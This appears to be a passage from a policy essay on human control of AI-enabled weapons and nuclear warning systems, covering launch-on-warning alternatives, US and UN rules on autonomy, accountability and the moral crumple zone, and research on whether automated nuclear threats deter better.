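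Dissent also has to reach someone willing to act on it. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge the prevailing assessment, but the unit did not prevent another surprise attack in October 2023. Both failures were missed attacks rather than false alarms, but a commander can ignore a second team in either case.

Sometimes the other side can explain what caused an alarm. Notices sent before a launch are especially useful because they don't take up the decision window. In October 2010, Russian strategic nuclear forces reported that Russia and China would exchange such notices. A telephone call during an alarm is weaker evidence, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both deny attacking. The call would help more if the caller gave details that staff could check, such as the launch site and path of a rocket that had gone off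 course.

Hayes suggests that nuclear-armed states should share their warning procedures with each other, because they lack even a common vocabulary for describing them. Too much detail could help an enemy design a deception, so governments could share their definitions and rules for launch notices while keeping sensor thresholds secret.

### Minutes and seconds

With only seconds left, a crew can use only checks that run automatically or that it completed before the alarm.

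| Measure | Nuclear alert | Air defence with seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Showing source data and its age | Suitable | Suitable for one or two facts, such as whether the object is climbing |
| Recording a person's judgement first | Suitable for warning crews | Usually too slow |
| Separate models | Suitable if their errors differ | Suitable if their errors differ and they run automatically |
| Software that only questions alarms | Suitable | Suitable for a clear conflict, alongside a detector that can raise alarms |
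| Second team | Suitable if already on duty | Too slow, but can check equipment between alarms |
| Contact with the other side | Advance notices; calls if leaders can wait | Automatic identification signals from civilian aircraft |

Commanders usually set their own deadline in targeting, so the first five measures could all fit if they allowed enough time. An air-defence crew has only until the missile arrives, but a government may be able to postpone its response to a nuclear warning.

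### Removing the nuclear deadline

One proposal would let the president order a response that could still be reversed. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls this "decide under attack". The president would order a strike by submarines, bombers already in the air and any silo missiles that survived, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and had killed the president, the strike would go ahead. Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, would keep both the silo missiles and the option of launching immediately.

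After the delayed order, the forces launch if the president does nothing, whereas before it no missile launches unless the president acts. The president has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, able to cancel the launch but no longer needed to start it.

A false warning followed by a loss of contact could therefore start a war. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, because a false warning and a launch order would have to coincide with the loss of the president or the whole command network. This argument is good for unrelated accidents, but one enemy could cause several of these failures. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake signals in several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that other means of communication would still be available, because no real attack would have taken place.

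A further safeguard would be to let the forces proceed only if sensors had also detected nuclear explosions. The Soviet reserve command post had to meet the same condition, and the United States already has satellite sensors that detect such explosions.

A stricter policy would forbid any order to retaliate until the first impact confirmed the attack. An explosion is much better evidence than a track on a screen, but it doesn't show who caused it. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) describes a bomber crash in Greenland that could have set off a nuclear explosion at an American base and been mistaken for the start of a Soviet attack.

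By waiting, the United States would also lose some of its silo missiles, and perhaps the president. Falcone and colleagues expect hundreds of the missiles to survive, but critics of what appears to be the same research summarise its result as at least 100 and possibly 200. A president can already choose to wait, so a formal policy would mainly change what staff prepare and rehearse.

Lowering the alert level, for example by storing warheads away from the missiles, would make a rapid launch physically impossible. A ten-minute false alarm could not then lead to the launch of a silo missile. But if a government returned the missiles to high alert during a crisis, an enemy might think it was preparing to attack.

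The United States could also give up its silo missiles. McDonnell argues that submarines alone carry enough weapons to devastate any attacker. Giving up the silo missiles would probably save money too. Fetter (2026) reports in *Forced Into the Right Decision?* that the estimated cost of Sentinel, a replacement missile, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025. A significant part of the increase was for silos and other ground infrastructure, which the old missiles would also have needed. NDU Press (2025) gives the opposing argument that the silos, spread over five states, would force an attacker to use many of its own warheads.

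A country can also reduce the pressure on its opponent to launch quickly. CFR's *Optimal Deterrence* proposes that the United States stop targeting other countries' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders. A Russian or Chinese leader who believed it had stopped would have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But target lists are secret and governments can change them, so it would be hard to verify that the United States was keeping such a promise.

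### Whether waiting would invite an attack

In *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (War on the Rocks), Adam Lowther and Derek Williams defend keeping missiles on high alert. They argue that Russian planners cannot know whether the American silos would be empty when the warheads arrived, and so must try to destroy every missile in the first strike. If the missiles were off alert, Russia could attack with fewer warheads, use satellites to find the surviving silos and attack those next.

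This is a good objection to taking the missiles off alert, but it is weaker against a policy of waiting for the first impact. After the first explosions the attack would no longer be in doubt, and surviving missiles still on alert could launch before a second wave arrived. The objection is weaker still against Winnefeld's proposal, which keeps the option of immediate launch.

Lowther and Williams also expect an enemy to attack the warning satellites first, while using cyberattacks and sabotage to disable command systems. A serious problem with giving no order until impact is that it would make those systems a more tempting target, since an enemy who destroyed them might hope to escape retaliation. But launch on warning also needs the satellites, communications and president to function during the first half hour. Winnefeld's delayed order handles the loss of the president better than either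 policy because it is already in place when the warheads arrive, although its safety against a false warning depends on being able to cancel it.

McDonnell criticises official policy for assuming that a surprise attack is a serious danger without comparing it with the danger of a mistaken launch. If either would lead to a similar nuclear war, the comparison depends mainly on which is more likely. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate implies a launch caused by a false alarm about once in 110 years, and the low end of their range implies one in 5,000 years. To be justified, launch on warning would have to prevent surprise attacks at least as often as it caused mistaken launches. Nobody can measure how often it prevents such attacks, because a deterred attack leaves no record.

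Still, an attacker would have to expect retaliation from submarines at sea even without launch on warning, so the extra deterrence is probably small. Lowther and Williams reply that submarines in port are easy targets and that new technology may make those at sea easier to find. They want mobile missiles, more hardened and deeply buried facilities, and bombers dispersed on alert. These would cost far more than a new procedure, but they would make it safer for a president to wait. Lowther and Williams agree with their critics that it is far sounder to have forces that can survive a first strike than to rely on launching them with incomplete information.

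## What do the rules require, and is there a case for human control apart from accuracy?

The rules that governments have written for AI in weapons and nuclear command would seldom require them to give crews a second radar or to practise waiting for the first impact, though a government can do either voluntarily. Nearly all of these rules give a person some role, and a few also entitle that person to information. But the main American and international texts set no minimum time for a check and do not require evidence from an independent source.

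### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the previous version. A commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

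"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats described the wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. That reason is sensible, since a captain under missile attack cannot deliberate like a planner who has a week. But the vagueness also makes the rule very hard to break, because a commander who gives each reviewer 20 seconds could call that appropriate too.

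The directive is more definite about information. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The data sources must also be auditable. The transponder display on USS Vincennes might well have failed this standard, because it could keep picking up signals from the wrong place without the operator noticing. But an operator may know that a system is working normally and still not know whether the aircraft on the screen is an airliner.

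The directive requires the weapon to finish its attack within the period and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The policy section does not set a minimum time for the operator to think or require a second source.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis seem to fit this description. Such systems still need testing and the ordinary approvals, but not the extra review, even though their operators have the least time to notice a mistake. A system meant to fire at equipment can still kill people, as happened in 2003 when Patriot's software labelled two crewed aircraft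 as missiles.

The directive also doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve. The Pentagon's general principles on AI still do. Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision-support systems need rules as urgently as autonomous weapons do, because a person can keep the formal authority to decide while losing the ability to use it.

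Even a proper human judgement can go out of date. In a hypothetical case in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether that selection allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks. A time limit on each approval would settle this question, and would also have been useful for old entries on a target list.

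### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for controllable AI, meaning that someone can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum never mentions human judgement. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the directive, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

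Congress was meanwhile considering its own law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would require supervision by human operators, a way to stop the system, "adequate monitoring data" and records of how the system selected its targets, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what human judgement would look like.

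The most useful part of the draft may be a register of failures and near misses, which could preserve some cases in which a crew correctly held fire. The committee also wants the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Nuclear decisions and nuclear warnings

American rules on AI and nuclear weapons focus on the president's order to use them. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft for 2027 would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Neither provision would stop software from producing a false warning that persuades a president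 to launch. The Senate draft also omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

An earlier American commitment was broader. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, and it repeated the commitment in its 2024 guidance on AI. "Informing" plausibly covers the crews who assess a missile warning. Trump's memorandum rescinded the 2024 guidance. It also ordered a new policy and a classified annex, so officials may have restored the commitment without making it public.

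In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was significant, but it was only one sentence in a summary of a meeting. The UN General Assembly went further in late 2025 with a resolution calling for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems that include AI. About 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The resolution is not binding.

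Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in Geneva for more than a decade. Their 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would limit a weapon's targets, area and period of operation, and require training for its users. It covers weapons that select and attack a target without human intervention, so software that only recommends targets would again fall outside it. The UN aimed for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reports that disagreement over definitions has been a major obstacle.

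| Text | The person's role | Time for a check | Information | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate judgement | No minimum | Clear display, system status | Not required |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's nuclear decision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Senate draft, fiscal 2027 | Supervising and stopping the system; deciding on a nuclear launch | Not specified | Adequate monitoring data | Not specified |
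| Biden–Xi statement | Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| General Assembly resolution | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | No minimum | Not specified | Not specified |
| Draft UN text (2025) | Judgement and control suited to the context | No minimum | Training | Not required |

An older rule requires more than any of these. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty binding on every state by custom. If no weapon is in the air and another satellite picture is available, it is hard to argue that ordering it is unfeasible. A ship's crew with fifteen seconds left can check very little. The duty therefore varies with the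 situation, as the meaning of "appropriate" does, but it lets a lawyer ask specifically whether the attacker could have done more to verify the target.

### Someone who can answer for a death

People who defend human control often have reasons other than accuracy. One is that killing should be the act of someone who can be morally responsible for it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists this capacity among those that people have and machines lack. If a program kills the wrong man, a developer can correct it, but the program cannot owe his family an explanation or feel remorse.

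The argument is harder to defend if the machine is more accurate. Suppose a targeting system would wrongly kill ten people in a campaign if it worked alone, and twenty if officers made the final decisions. Insisting on the officers would then lead to ten more wrongful deaths so that a person was responsible for each strike, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to those ten people.

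A commander could also take responsibility earlier, by choosing to use the system in a particular place for a particular time. Armies already accept this for weapons such as the Harpy. This argument is less convincing when the system is too opaque for its users to foresee what it might mistake for a target, a problem Wood and Rebera discuss at length. Someone who switches on such a weapon is responsible for taking the risk, but may not have understood it.

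A person's presence also does not guarantee that they are responsible in any meaningful sense. Wood and Rebera accept that someone in or on the loop may be unable to understand the system or to intervene in time. The moral argument therefore supports having someone who knows enough to answer for how an armed force uses a system. It gives much weaker support to having someone hurriedly approve every strike.

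### Legal blame and the moral crumple zone

Legal accountability raises a similar difficulty. A state remains responsible for what its forces do, whether or not they use AI. But a court can convict an individual of a war crime only if that person had the required intent or knowledge. When software developers, analysts and commanders all contribute to an attack, perhaps none of them meets that requirement. Having a named officer approve each attack seems to solve this problem.

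Amoroso and colleagues apply the law to the reported use of Lavender. They argue that if commanders knew that about 10% of the people it marked were not proper targets, the commanders accepted a virtual certainty of attacking some of them. In the authors' view, this breaches the rules on distinguishing fighters from civilians and could make individuals criminally liable. That conclusion seems too quick if it rests on the error rate alone, since the law does not require perfect intelligence and a careful review might have removed many of the mistakes. It is much stronger if commanders knew the rate and still allowed checks that could not find the errors, when only self-imposed targets prevented longer checks.

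The law is less settled for nuclear warning. Amoroso and colleagues discuss "putative" self-defence, in which a state honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake can excuse the use of force, and a legal excuse would not undo the deaths caused by a launch on a false alarm.

Putting an officer's name on a decision can also direct blame at the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although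 a control panel light had misled them. The light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The shootdown of Flight 752 fits the idea only partly. According to Iran's judiciary, a court in 2023 sentenced the commander of the missile unit to ten years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. By Iran's account, the commander fired without the approval he needed, so he had some control over the outcome. But he did not decide to keep Tehran's airport open on a night when Iran expected an attack, or design a network in which a missile unit might not have the list of cleared flights.

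The prospect of blame also affects what an officer decides. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that officers who override a machine will take the blame if they are wrong, whereas officers who accept bad advice can blame the machine. If so, accepting the machine's advice is the safest choice for an officer's career. A military that wants officers to veto alarms they doubt would have to protect those who reject an alarm for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. It would also have to investigate whoever decided how much time and information the officers had.

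### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After reviewing 41 such policies, mostly for civilian uses such as courts and public services, he concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can win acceptance for a flawed system by assuring the public that a person makes the final decision.

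Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. For targeting software, that evidence could come from testing reviewers on files that contain known mistakes. A commander could no longer defend a system merely by saying that an officer approves every strike.

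Green's proposal suits targeting better than the defence of a ship. A welfare office or a targeting staff can keep working without an algorithm, but a crew facing several fast missiles may have no alternative to automatic fire. His argument is a reason to stop accepting a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe, but it does not justify removing the reviewer from a system already in use, because an army could do that to save money and keep the flawed software.

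### Whether reluctance saves lives

People sometimes decline to kill even when the rules allow it. George Orwell recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The man was a legitimate target, and a perfect classifier would have labelled him as one. Wood and Rebera argue that machines can miss such reasons for restraint because nobody can write them all down as rules. This may underrate current language models, which could probably describe why Orwell hesitated. But a military would have to want this kind of restraint built into its software, and might well remove it once an enemy soldier escaped because of it.

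Human reluctance to kill is not reliable either. Soldiers also kill from anger, fear or revenge, and they feel less sympathy for a man who appears as a name and a score on a list than for one they can see holding up his trousers. In Weiner and Kütt's simulation, most people who played the president launched nuclear weapons. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) argues that critics of nuclear automation trust people as uncritically as its supporters trust AI. Some people, possibly including a national leader, take more risks when every option looks bad.

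Reluctance can also be dangerous when the threat is real. A crew that hesitates to fire at an incoming missile may die. Reluctance does less harm in nuclear retaliation, because once an attack has destroyed a country's cities, killing millions of people in return will not bring anyone back. It might then be best to have a person in the system who refuses to launch. But a rival who expected the refusal might be less afraid to attack, which is why some strategists want a machine to retaliate automatically.

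### The case for an automatic response

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions made in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send an order.

There is a serious argument for this proposal, which would move human judgement to before a crisis. A president who chooses the response in advance, with lawyers and advisers present, may decide better than one who has seven minutes during an alarm. An enemy also could not escape retaliation by killing the president first.

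A decision made in advance cannot use what people learn on the day. A rule written in calm conditions would not account for Norway's research rocket or a faulty chip unless its designers had thought of them. The system would also depend on the same warning data as the president, so faster processing would not correct a false alarm. Submarines at sea, together with named successors or delayed orders, could ensure retaliation without giving the decision to a machine.

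The Soviet reserve system usually called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, was more cautious than its name suggests. It allowed a launch only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain that it detected explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, then passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. A false report of approaching missiles would not have been enough to trigger a launch, and a person still had the final decision.

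### Why automatic threats are believable

Automation may also make a government's threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy both countries. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A government could commit itself to a threat in the same way by letting a computer launch its missiles automatically.

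Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with 800 British adults in 2023. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that a computer would launch if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack. Those who read about the computer put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. Of that group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide.

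They then ran a version with milder wording on about 1,060 members of the public, and another on 117 members of the British parliament. All three studies gave some support to the idea that automated threats are more believable or more effective, but the results were somewhat inconsistent. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports that the public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the politicians did not.

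The scenario gave the threat a large advantage, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the machine was on, which a real government would have to guess. Even so, between 42% and 47% of people in the first study supported crossing the line.

Automating a nuclear threat can make it a better deterrent and still make a nuclear strike more likely. Suppose, with invented figures loosely based on the survey, that NATO has a 47% chance of crossing the line if Putin keeps control, and that he would then launch one time in five. The risk of a nuclear strike is about 9%. If automation lowers the chance of crossing to 42% but makes a launch certain after a crossing, the risk rises to 42%, more than four times as high. To keep the risk at 9%, automation would have to lower the chance of crossing to about 9%.

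False alarms add to the risk because the machine in the experiment responds to what its sensors detect, whether or not NATO has done anything. If the sensors had a 5% chance of a false detection during the crisis, the total risk would rise by about three percentage points, and in those cases Russia would attack a rival that had backed down. The threat is believable because nobody can stop the launch, but this also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them, but they warn that some leaders may find them tempting.

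### Reassuring a rival

A promise of human control can instead reassure a rival. If Chinese leaders believe that an American machine cannot start a nuclear war by itself, they have one less reason to fear an accident and to make their own forces respond faster. This benefit depends on China believing the promise and considering the president less likely than the machine to launch by mistake, since a rival who thought the president reckless might prefer the machine. The president does not have to be a better judge of warnings than the machine.

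According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. However, Clingendael Spectator reports that Russia insists a person remains in control of Perimeter and of Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone. Other governments cannot easily check these statements. A state could promise human control but secretly automate the launch, or announce an automatic launch system but secretly keep an override.

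The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Some safeguards would be easier to verify than others. Inspectors could check whether a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, and putting the two back together would take long enough for others to notice. But inspectors at a missile silo cannot tell whether the software in a distant command post has an override, and changing that software might take only minutes.
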